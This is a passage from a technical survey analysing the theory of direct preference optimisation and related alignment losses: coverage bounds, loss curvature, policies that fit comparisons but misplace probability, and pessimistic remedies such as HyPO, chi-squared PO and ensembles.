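$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi) = \log\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\big[e^{\bar e}\big] - \mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\bar e] \le \mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\big[e^{\bar e}-1-\bar e\big] \le \frac{e^{A}}{2}\,\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}\big[\bar e^{\,2}\big],$$

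where $A \ge 0$ is an upper limit on the centred error. Agarwal and colleagues bound the two parts of the divergence separately, which prevents the terms linear in $\bar e$ from cancelling. Keeping them together gives a bound of $\frac{e^A}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}$. If $\epsilon_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, halving this bound takes four times as much data, while halving the square-root terms takes sixteen times as much.

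Replacing $R$ by $A$ matters even more. Under the assumption on log-probabilities, every possible response has probability at least $e^{-R/4}$, so there are at most $e^{R/4}$ responses. This means $e^R$ is at least the fourth power of the number of responses. For 500-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000, $R$ would have to exceed 20,000.

The two bounds differ greatly even for three responses. With $R = 8$ (which allows probabilities down to 0.135), $C = 2$, $c = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the printed bound is 1.54. This is a weak bound because the divergence cannot exceed 2 in this case. If $\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ differ by at most a factor of 1.5 on every response, $A$ is at most 0.81 and the shorter argument gives a bound of 0.0011.

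The exponential factor appears because the coverage assumption applies only to the benchmark's responses, and the trained policy may often give other responses. If the same $C$ also covered the responses of $\pi$, the divergence would be at most $2\sqrt{C\epsilon/c}$ on average, with no exponential. Direct Nash Optimization makes a similar assumption.

### Curvature of the logistic and squared losses

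The second derivative of DPO's logistic loss is $\beta^2\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$, which falls from $\beta^2/4$ at a margin of $z = 0$ to about $0.0066\beta^2$ at $\beta z = 5$. The squared loss $(z-\tau)^2$ has a second derivative of 2 everywhere. (Agarwal and colleagues give its constant as $\frac12$ in the text of their first version, which is valid but smaller than necessary.) The table shows the margin error consistent with an excess loss of 0.001, calculated from the curvature at the best margin with $\beta = 1$.

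| Loss | Labellers who agree | Best margin | Curvature | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Logistic | 75% | 1.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Logistic | 95% | 3 | 0.045 | 0.21 |
| Logistic | 99.3% | 5 | 0.0066 | 0.55 |
| Squared | any | $\tau(2P-1)$ | 2 | 0.03 |

An error of 0.55 changes the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of 1.7, and an error of 0.03 changes it by 3%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice for DPO, the logistic errors are ten times as large, and the ratio in the fourth row could be wrong by a factor of about 240. Such errors are possible under the logistic loss because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large margins. This flatness also magnifies errors in the proof for Direct Nash Optimization.

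Comparing curvatures is fair only if $\epsilon_n$ is similar for both losses, because multiplying a loss by ten multiplies both its curvature and its excess by ten without changing the trained policy. Comparing the standard errors of the fitted margins avoids this problem. Suppose 1,000 labellers judge one pair and training fits their votes exactly. If the true agreement is 99.3%, the standard error is 0.39 under the logistic loss with $\beta = 1$ and 0.005 under the squared loss with $\tau = 1$. At 75% agreement, the standard errors are 0.073 and 0.027. The squared loss therefore has an advantage, but it is modest when labellers often disagree.

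Disagreement among labellers also makes the expected logistic loss penalise margins that are much too large. At $\beta z = 10$ the curvature of the logistic loss is only 0.000045. But if 75% of labellers agree, a policy with that margin has an excess loss of 1.94, because it is confidently wrong about a quarter of the labels. This excess corresponds to an effective curvature of 0.049, which is about 1,000 times the curvature at that margin. The theorem can use the larger figure because it requires curvature only around the optimum and only in the expected loss. When labels are nearly unanimous, this effect disappears and the constant falls exponentially as the margins grow. Agarwal and colleagues note that the same exponential dependence is typical of related analyses.

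A sample can look unanimous even when labellers disagree. When a network memorises one label per pair, the IPO loss starts to rise once a margin passes $\tau$, while the DPO loss keeps falling. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* makes this contrast between the two empirical losses. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues observed the contrast in a synthetic bandit problem, where DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both losses limit only the ratio between the two compared responses, not the distance of either probability from the reference policy.

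### A test on summarization

Agarwal and colleagues compared the losses on the TL;DR dataset, in which human judges chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. They started from a T5 model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on summaries from the dataset, and trained it for 20,000 steps with 32 comparisons per step. They combined each of two losses, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ and the squared loss $(\beta z-1)^2$, with each of two base policies, the reference policy and the constant 1. For each combination they tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss gave similar results at all three values, and they report its results at 0.5.

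Gemini 1.0 Ultra, prompted to prefer short, high-quality summaries, compared each policy's summaries with those of the initial model. Both logistic variants peaked at around 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared-loss variants improved about as fast at first, then stayed level for the rest of training.

The probabilities of the responses in the dataset followed the same pattern. Under the logistic loss, the log-likelihoods of winning and losing responses both fell sharply, and those of the losing responses fell faster, so the margins kept growing. Under the squared loss both fell only mildly. At the end of training, the average margin and the estimated curvature were:

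| Loss | Base policy | Average margin | Estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | reference policy | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | 1 | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | reference policy | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | 1 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The curvature estimates omit a factor of $\beta^2$. Including it gives a logistic curvature of about 0.0000066 with respect to the margin itself when $\beta = 0.1$. The squared-loss margins are also puzzling for $\beta = 0.5$, because an average margin of 4.7 implies an average loss of at least 1.79, while the untrained reference policy has a loss of exactly 1. These margins would make more sense for $\beta = 0.1$, where the squared loss has a curvature of 0.02. For either value of $\beta$, the squared loss is thousands of times more curved than the logistic loss at these margins.

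The choice of base policy had a smaller effect. With the squared loss, the reference policy was consistently better than 1. With the logistic loss, the two variants did equally well against the initial model. In a direct comparison, the judge slightly preferred the variant without a reference policy at first and strongly preferred DPO after about 5,000 steps, but by then both had collapsed.

These results agree with the theorem's prediction that flat regions of the loss are dangerous, but they test it only loosely. The theorem bounds the divergence from $\pi^\star$, which nobody can observe here and which differs for each loss. Agarwal and colleagues did not estimate $\epsilon_n$ or $C$, and $R$ is a maximum margin, not an average one.

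The comparison changes the strength of regularisation as well as the curvature. If 75% of labellers agree on a pair, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ has a target margin of 11, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 59,000. The squared loss with $\beta = 0.5$ has a target margin of 1, which multiplies it by 2.7. The logistic policy might therefore have gone wrong simply because its target was so far from the starting point. Comparing checkpoints at equal divergence from the reference policy would help separate the two explanations.

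### Early stopping and cross-entropy constraints

Agarwal and colleagues treat other common safeguards as restrictions of the policy class. The cross-entropy of a policy relative to a fixed policy $\pi_0$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(\pi_0,\pi) = -\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_0}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

A constraint $\mathrm{CE}(\pi_0,\pi)\le\lambda$ removes policies that give low probability to responses that $\pi_0$ often produces. Methods such as SLiC-HF and CPO add the cross-entropy to the loss as a penalty, which has a similar effect.

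Such a constraint can separate policies that no preference loss can. The two policies that earlier gave responses A and B probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and of 0.03 and 0.01, have the same margin, so a set based on a loss threshold contains either both or neither. Suppose a third response C takes the remaining probability and the reference policy $\pi_0$ is (0.20, 0.20, 0.60). The cross-entropies are then 1.01 and 1.65, so a limit of 1.2 keeps only the first policy. The constraint is weaker against policies that add responses $\pi_0$ never gives. Moving 30% of a policy's probability to such a response, taken proportionally from all the others, raises the cross-entropy by only 0.36.

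Early stopping instead keeps the parameters near their starting values. If each step of gradient descent moves them by at most $s$, they end within $Ts$ of the start after $T$ steps, regardless of the comparisons in the data. Agarwal and colleagues cite works that treat early stopping as such a distance limit, but these mostly study regression and other simple models, so the treatment is an approximation for a large network. A run that stops early also might not reach the lowest loss within that distance, and any gap between the two losses adds to $\epsilon_n$.

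Both restrictions keep the policies near a chosen starting point, whatever their preference loss, and training then looks for a small loss among those policies. A loss threshold instead keeps the policies that predict the labels well, however far they are from that point. A smaller class reduces $\epsilon_n$, but the theorem still requires $\pi^\star$ to belong to it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-entropy constraint amounts to assuming that the benchmark is near $\pi_0$, and they suggest that this is more plausible when $\pi_0$ is closer to the winning responses, as in CPO.

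## Policies that fit the comparisons and still answer badly

A preference loss depends only on the responses in the data, but a policy divides its probability among all possible responses. Policies can therefore agree with the labellers on every comparison and still differ in most of what they write.

### Three responses, one of them never compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. All the comparisons are between A and B, labellers prefer A 75% of the time, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. With $\beta = 1$, a policy minimises the population DPO loss exactly when it gives A three times the probability of B. The policies (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.015, 0.005, 0.98) both do so. They have the same loss in the population and on every possible sample, but their total variation distance is 0.78.

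The table assumes that C is as bad as B, so the rewards are 1.1, 0 and 0. The last column is the objective behind DPO, which is expected reward minus the divergence from the reference policy.

| Policy | Population DPO loss | Expected reward | Divergence from reference | Regularised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.693 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.562 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
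| (0.015, 0.005, 0.98) | 0.562 | 0.02 | 0.99 | −0.97 |

The last policy has the lowest possible loss, yet it is much worse than no training. It would be the exact solution if the reward of C were 5.3 instead of 0, and comparisons of A with B cannot distinguish the two cases. A million more of them would determine the ratio of A's probability to B's more precisely but would not constrain the probability of C. Ten comparisons of A with C would probably be enough to tell the second policy from the third, because the second predicts that A wins 75% of them and the third predicts 1.5%.

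As before, the loss fixes only the ratio of the two compared probabilities. Here both fall by a factor of 40, and the lost probability goes to C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss over a finite set of responses has a unique minimiser, because the loss is strictly convex in the policy's log-ratios. Strict convexity requires the sampled pairs to connect all the responses, directly or through a chain, but no pair in the example includes C.

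The optimiser then determines which minimiser training returns. If each response has its own parameter, gradient descent from the reference policy never changes C's parameter and ends at about (0.52, 0.17, 0.30), a harmless policy. In a neural network the responses share parameters, so an update that favours A over B can also change the probability of C relative to both. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a training run in which the probabilities of the winning and losing responses both fell, although the relative change still favoured the winner. The lost probability must have gone to responses outside the pair.

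Unanimous labels constrain the policy even less, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio of A's probability to B's grows. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that on some real datasets the minimisers of such losses ignore the reference policy completely, and that in those cases early stopping changes the result greatly.

### When sampling from the current policy helps

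Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, study the set $\Theta$ of all global optimisers of the preference loss. In their setting, a prompt has $n$ suboptimal responses and one optimal response $y^\star$, which always beats the others. Each of $M$ rounds samples two different responses and labels them. $\Theta$ contains the parameters with zero loss in every round, so it is a version space in Mitchell's sense.

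Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a fixed sampling policy. Suppose it draws some suboptimal response $\bar y$ with probability at most $\epsilon$, as either member of the pair, while the model being trained gives $\bar y$ a probability of at least $c$ in some round. Then with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon M$, some member of $\Theta$ satisfies

$$\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x) \le 1 - c.$$

The proof uses two facts. First, a pair's loss is zero once the loser's probability is zero, however small the winner's probability is. Second, the chance that $\bar y$ never appears in $M$ rounds is at least $(1-2\epsilon)^M \ge 1 - 2\epsilon M$, and the loss then doesn't penalize a policy for giving $\bar y$ high probability. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, $c = 0.98$ and 1,000 rounds, there is at least an 80% chance that some zero-loss policy gives the best response a probability of at most 2%.

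The theorem proves that a bad optimiser exists, but training may not find it. If the policy class is rich enough, one exists for every $c$ below 1, whatever the current model. The condition on the current model makes the failure plausible, since nothing in training pushes a model that already favours $\bar y$ away from it.

In Theorem 3.2, each round samples from the latest policy instead. A response that loses gets probability zero from then on, so every round eliminates one suboptimal response. After more than $n+1$ rounds, every member of $\Theta$ gives $y^\star$ a probability of 1. In the three-response example, a policy that gives C a probability of 98% would soon sample C for a comparison, and C would lose.

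This argument needs some repair. If B beats C in one round and A beats B in the next, zero loss requires B to have positive probability for the first pair and zero probability for the second. No policy does both, so $\Theta$ is empty and the theorem holds trivially. The idea still works for sequences of policies whose loss approaches zero, provided that training doesn't suppress responses that have yet to lose. It also depends heavily on sampling without replacement. If the two draws were independent, a policy with 98% probability on C would produce C twice in 96% of pairs. Counting A and B together as the alternative to C, it would take about 26 pairs on average to get two different responses.

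Xie, Goyal and colleagues conclude that each round should reduce the loss substantially. Otherwise, a response that lost to a better one can return and win against a worse one, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. They also conclude that the ideal pair would contain one response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. Direct Nash Optimization measures coverage on such pairs.

Their experiments do not directly test the theorems. The experiments use labels smoothed by how often a tree search visited each response, so a three-to-one ratio of visits gives a target probability of 0.75 and the loss cannot reach zero. The search also uses the correct answers. On ARC-C, a set of science questions, the method raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 60.6% to 76.4%, and the online version did better than an offline variant.

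### Global coverage and coverage near the reference policy

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with the older two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains a policy on its own samples to maximise the objective behind DPO under that reward. The analysis assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reference policy generates the data.

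They compare two coverage conditions, global and local. Global coverage is all-policy coverage with coefficient $C_{\text{glo}}$, which holds if the reference gives every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. Local coverage, with coefficient $C_{\text{loc}}$, applies only to policies within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the reference, so $C_{\text{loc}} \le C_{\text{glo}}$.

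**A failure of DPO.** Song and colleagues make a generous assumption about training. They suppose that the reward implied by the DPO policy is right, including the constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot identify, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy. Even this is not enough when the reference never writes some response $y_3$. Let $\pi^\star$ be the optimal policy, and define

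$$\pi(y_i) = \pi^\star(y_i)\,e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}\quad (i = 1, 2), \qquad \pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}.$$

The implied rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which the assumption allows, and the probability they lose goes to $y_3$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $y_3$ receives 9.5% of the probability. Because the reference gives $y_3$ no probability, the divergence is infinite and the regularised value is $-\infty$. A similar construction works for IPO.

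A language model gives every response some probability, so the infinity is an artefact, but the model can still misplace probability in this way. Without the generous assumption, the policy could put nearly all its probability on $y_3$ and still have no error, as in the three-response example.

**A guarantee under global coverage.** The DPO policy is optimal for its own implied reward $\hat r$, so its shortfall in regularised value is at most

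$$\mathbb E_{y_1\sim\pi^\star,\,y_2\sim\pi}\big[(r^\star-\hat r)(y_1) - (r^\star-\hat r)(y_2)\big].$$

The shortfall is at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ times the root-mean-square error on data pairs, where the factor $C_{\text{glo}}$ comes from moving both responses to the data distribution. With $C_{\text{glo}} = 20$ and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.2.

If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, because otherwise the reference policy would score higher on the RLHF objective. The same proof then gives a guarantee for RLHF with the local coefficient in place of $C_{\text{glo}}$.

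$\beta$ determines how much weaker the local condition is. Under the exact RLHF solution, a response's probability is at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times its reference probability. With $R' = 1$, this bound is 7.4 for $\beta = 1$ and nearly 500 million for $\beta = 0.1$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be exponentially large even when the divergence is small, and conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF.

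RLHF has a guarantee that DPO lacks because its reward is bounded and its penalty is computed on the policy's own samples. DPO's implied reward is a log-ratio with no natural bound. Adding one would help, and the paper shows that DPO restricted to policies with a divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ has the same kind of guarantee as RLHF. The paper also disputes the common claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent. Equivalence requires the implied reward to be right for every response, but training can only make it accurate on average over the sampled responses.

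Neither method can make up for missing comparisons when the data come from a different policy. In the three-response example, the reference policy covers C but the data don't, so a reward model may give C any reward within its range. With rewards between $-1$ and 1 and $\beta = 1$, RLHF could still give C a probability of 65%. A limit on the divergence would not exclude any policy, because no policy over three responses diverges from the uniform policy by more than 1.10.

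### A penalty on the policy's own samples

Since filtering policies by divergence is impractical, Song and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty. Their Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds $\lambda$ times the divergence to the DPO loss and estimates the divergence from unlabeled responses sampled from the current policy during training. With a very small $\lambda$, the method would choose the policy closest to the reference among those that fit the comparisons, which in the example is (0.48, 0.16, 0.36). The penalty prevents a collapse onto C but does not measure whether C is bad.

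The experiments used two Pythia models, trained on the TL;DR summaries with three random seeds, and GPT-4 as the judge. They also used Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its last four layers trained on general chat data.

| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
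| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | 28.4% | 30.7% |

Unlike offline DPO, HyPO requires sampling during training. Its win rate on summaries was still lower than published win rates for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

### When both probabilities should fall

Moving probability away from the compared responses is sometimes right. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can correctly raise the probability of an optimal response that never appears in the data while lowering the probability of every response that does.

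Suppose there are three responses, described by a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3, and the policy class contains only policies proportional to $e^{w \times \text{feature}}$. The data compare only the first two responses, and the second wins 73% of the time. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, this fixes $w$ at 1, which gives the responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The probabilities of both compared responses fall from 0.33, while that of the third doubles. This policy is correct if the third response's reward exceeds the second's by as much as the second's exceeds the first's.

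With the restricted class, a policy can't change the third response's probability without also changing the ratio of the first two. The data therefore have global coverage in terms of features, even though one response is missing. In a language model, nobody knows whether the features generalise this well, so a fall in the probabilities of the first two responses is weak evidence either way. The training run would look the same if the third response were a bad one.

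### The "undesirable solution space"

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* describes a failure that can occur even when the data cover every response. Let $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when a policy ranks a pair as the labeller did. The paper defines the undesirable solution space as

$$\mathcal U = \{\pi : \delta_{\text{ref}} < \delta_\pi < 0\}.$$

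Policies in $\mathcal U$ improve on the reference policy but still rank the pair wrongly, like the IPO policy in the earlier example. The exact solution of the RLHF objective has $\delta_{\pi^\star} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. It therefore lies in $\mathcal U$ whenever the reference favours the loser by more than $\Delta r/\beta$. For example, if the reference favours the loser by 10 to 1, 75% of labellers prefer the winner and $\beta = 1$, the solution still favours the loser by 10 to 3.

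The paper claims that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if this never happens. It concedes in a note at the start of its proofs that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^\star}$. The note attributes the difference to the loss, which it says always falls as $\delta_\pi$ rises, so that DPO's optimum would be infinite. That is true for a single label. When a quarter of the labels disagree with the rest, the expected loss has its minimum exactly at the RLHF solution. In the example, moving the two responses to equal probability would raise this loss from 0.562 to 0.671. If all labels agree, DPO's optimum is infinite even for pairs that the reference ranks correctly. The condition therefore doesn't determine whether the methods are equivalent, although it identifies pairs that a perfectly fitted policy will rank wrongly.

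Such pairs are common. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and $\beta = 0.1$, the condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a standard dataset. The average $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20, while $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.7. That average implies that labellers prefer the winner just 50.5% of the time, so the reward model's scale probably doesn't match the Bradley-Terry model. If labellers preferred the winner 75% of the time and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ were normally distributed, the condition would still fail for about 37% of pairs.

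But a negative $\delta_\pi$ doesn't necessarily mean that a policy answers badly. The probability of one exact response falls with its length. If each token lowers the log-probability by an average of one nat (natural-log unit), a response with 50 extra tokens is $e^{50}$ times less likely, even if it is better and the policy often writes something similar.

The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization, subtracts a margin from the DPO log-odds, so a policy must favour the winner more strongly to reach the same loss. The margin is $\gamma\,[1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + 1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$. With a large enough $\gamma$, the optimal policy ranks every pair in the dataset correctly. This assumes consistent labels, since no policy can satisfy two opposite labels for one pair. For a response with probability $e^{-100}$ and the recommended $\gamma = 0.25$, the margin would be of order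 $10^{43}$, so the experiments must have rescaled the probabilities somehow.

On AlpacaEval 2.0 the method had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The difference was larger when the reference had first been fine-tuned on rejected responses from part of the data:

| Share of data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
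| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The constrained method's score fell from the 34.0% it had reached with the uncorrupted reference and the same judge, although the paper calls the method robust. Part of that drop may be due to the smaller amount of training data left.

The remedy does not help with the three-response example. Both policies rank A above B by the same margin, so neither is in $\mathcal U$, and the added margin puts no further constraint on C.

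### A chi-squared penalty

Pessimistic methods address the missing comparisons directly. Huang and colleagues rule out single-policy guarantees for general preferences, but in the same paper they obtain one for Bradley-Terry rewards by changing a single function in DPO. For each response, DPO uses $\log z$, where $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and their method, $\chi$PO, uses $z + \log z$. The extra term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of the ratio and so penalizes large ratios much more than the Kullback-Leibler divergence does.

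If the implied rewards of any two responses differ by at most $V$, DPO can make a response up to $e^{V/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, and $\chi$PO can make it at most $1 + V/\beta$ times as likely. For $V = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 for DPO and 11 for $\chi$PO. If the reference policy generated the data and gives C a probability of 1%, the DPO limit permits a policy that gives C a probability of 98%, while $\chi$PO caps it at 11%. The $\chi$PO cap also applies to good responses, so an excellent answer that the reference policy rarely writes cannot become the usual one.

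The guarantee requires the reference policy to match the policy that generated the data. In the original example they differ, and a policy of about (0.0149, 0.0051, 0.98) exactly minimises the $\chi$PO loss when $\beta = 1$. A tight enough bound $V$ would exclude this policy, but it would also exclude the corresponding policy under DPO.

### A supervised term

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), Liu, Lu and colleagues add a supervised term, $-\eta\log\pi(y\mid x)$, to the DPO loss and average this term over a baseline distribution, such as the winning responses. They derive it from a max-min problem like that of Zhan and colleagues. For a convex class of reward functions, the adversarial reward function drops out of the calculation, and only the supervised term remains.

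The term distinguishes the two policies in the example. If A wins 75% of the time and B wins 25%, the term's average value before weighting is 0.79 for (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and 4.47 for (0.015, 0.005, 0.98). Among all policies that fit the comparisons, it is lowest for (0.75, 0.25, 0), which gives C zero probability.

That is the safe choice if C is bad, but if C has a reward of 5.3, the policy falls 3.9 short of the best regularised value. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only bounds the shortfall against policies that the data cover. The two parts of the loss can also conflict. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's target ratio of A to B is again 59,000, while the supervised term's target is still three.

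### An ensemble that does not know the data distribution

Public preference datasets often contain responses from proprietary models whose probabilities are unavailable. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes an ensemble method for this case, PEPO. It works as follows:

1. Divide the comparisons into $L$ separate subsets and train one DPO-like policy on each.
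2. Rescale each policy so that its average log-ratio to the reference is zero on the compared responses outside its own subset.
3. Give each response the lowest of its $L$ rescaled values, and normalise the result.

The rescaling makes the policies comparable. Suppose the two policies from the example form an ensemble. After rescaling, both assign 0.58 to A and 0.19 to B, but one assigns 0.19 to C and the other 37.7. Taking the smaller value for each response gives 0.58, 0.19 and 0.19, which normalise to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The ensemble rejects the bad policy because its members disagree about C.

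No subset of the comparisons contains C, so every member of the ensemble could learn the same policy, (0.015, 0.005, 0.98), and the ensemble would return it. Its regularised value would be 1.26 below that of the covered policy (0.75, 0.25, 0), however many comparisons there were. Under the theorem as stated, this gap should shrink, so the theorem needs a further rule for responses that appear in no comparison, such as giving them the lowest permitted score.

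The guarantee covers finite sets of prompts $\mathcal X$ and responses $\mathcal A$. Up to logarithmic factors and powers of the maximum reward $R_{\max}$, the shortfall from a comparator is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\star e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C^\star$ measures coverage of the comparator alone. The factor $|\mathcal A|^2$ makes the bound useless for whole responses from a language model. The required ensemble is also large, with 19 members for one prompt, three responses and $\delta = 0.05$. The experiments used two or three.

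Training all the members takes no more compute than DPO, since each trains on only its share of the data. Generation takes more because every response requires all the members. An exact sampler proposes responses from one member and rejects many of them, especially when the members disagree. A version that needs less compute takes the minimum across members token by token. Neither method produces a single model that a developer could train further.

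The experiments used UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. This violates the assumptions behind the other two pessimistic methods. The win rates compare each method's best epoch with the initial model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and have standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Ensemble, token by token | $\chi$PO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
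| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Ordinary DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while the ensemble's levelled off. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons was not the best one. This is direct evidence that a policy with lower population loss can give worse responses in practice.

### Conformal uncertainty sets

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction, which turns any predictor's scores into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. They train a pilot DPO policy on part of the labelled data and calculate its log loss on each label in another part. A pair's prediction set contains every possible label whose loss is below a high quantile of these losses. They convert each prediction set into a set of plausible reward differences, then train the final policy on unlabelled pairs to maximise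 its expected log-likelihood under the worst difference in the set.

With two responses, if the prediction set contains both labels, every reward difference is plausible, and the worst case reduces the policy's margin to zero. If the set contains one label, the lowest plausible preference for that label is $1-\gamma/\alpha$, where $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are the permitted error rates for labels and reward differences. This lower limit is the policy's target. For $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the target is a preference of 80%, regardless of the pilot's confidence.

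The method therefore excludes overconfident policies, such as those that memorise single labels. But it also introduces a bias, and Liu, Xu and colleagues prove with a lower bound that more unlabelled pairs cannot remove it. This bias can be large. In the three-response example, labellers choose B over A a quarter of the time, so with $\gamma = 0.05$ and a well-fitted pilot, the prediction set for A and B contains both labels. The final policy then gives A and B equal probability, although labellers prefer A three to one.

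The objective doesn't exclude policies that put their probability on C, because it depends only on margins between sampled responses. Adding unlabelled pairs of A and C would not help if the pilot assigned probabilities of 0.015, 0.005 and 0.98 to A, B and C. The pilot would favour C so strongly that the prediction set would contain only the label "C wins", and the guarantee would not apply because the calibration data contain no pairs of A and C.

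The main language model experiment trained Qwen3 8B on rankings of six responses. At the same target coverage, the final policy's prediction sets for rankings were on average 2.8% smaller than those of ordinary DPO. Its accuracy on pairs was 66.6%, against 66.5% for DPO. These figures measure how well the policy predicts preferences among given responses. Two policies that differ only in how often they write C would score the same on comparisons of A with B.

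## Algorithms that confine their policies to a set

A constraint removes some policies from consideration instead of only penalizing them. Two recent algorithms build a set of plausible policies and choose each comparison from within it. On-policy DPO doesn't compute a set, but its trained policies provably land in a region around the target that shrinks from round to round. The data might also cover the policies in a smaller set more easily, and a short calculation shows when this happens.

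### A set built from demonstrations

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, narrow down the policies before asking for any comparisons. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, is meant for tasks such as robot control, where trying out a bad policy can damage hardware. The learner starts with $n$ reward-free trajectories of $H$ steps from an expert policy $\pi^\star$. It fits a policy $\hat\pi$ to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood (behavioral cloning) and uses the same trajectories to compute an estimate $\hat P$ of the transition probabilities.

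The set contains every policy whose trajectories are distributed similarly to those of the clone:

$$\hat\Pi = \big\{\pi\in\Pi : d\big(\mathbb P^{\pi}_{\hat P},\,\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}_{\hat P}\big)\le b_n\big\}.$$

Here $\mathbb P^{\pi}_{P}$ is the distribution of trajectories when $\pi$ acts under transitions $P$, and $d$ is the Hellinger distance, the square root of the squared distance used for the likelihood set. The radius $b_n$ must be large enough for the set to contain the expert. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the expert and the clone under $\hat P$ is at most the sum of three distances:

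- The expert under $\hat P$ is within $\sqrt{R_2}$ of the expert under the true transitions, where $R_2$ bounds the squared error of the transition model.
- The expert is within $\sqrt{R_1}$ of the clone under the true transitions, where $R_1$ bounds the squared error of cloning.
- The clone under the true transitions is within $\sqrt{H C R_2}$ of the clone under $\hat P$. The concentrability coefficient $C$ appears because the expert collected the data for $\hat P$, but this distance concerns the states that the clone visits.

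Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest probability with which the expert reaches any state and action that it ever reaches at a given step. Macuglia and colleagues assume that $p_{\min}$ is positive and show that $C\le 1+2\sqrt{R_1}/p_{\min}$. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the radius is

$$b_n = \frac{c_1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{H\Big(1+\frac{2c_1}{p_{\min}\sqrt n}\Big)}\right),$$

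where $c_1^2 = 4|\mathcal S|\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)$ and $c_2^2 = 4|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|\log(2nH/\delta)$. The number of deterministic policies is $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$, so $c_1^2/n$ is close to the familiar $\log|\Pi|/n$.

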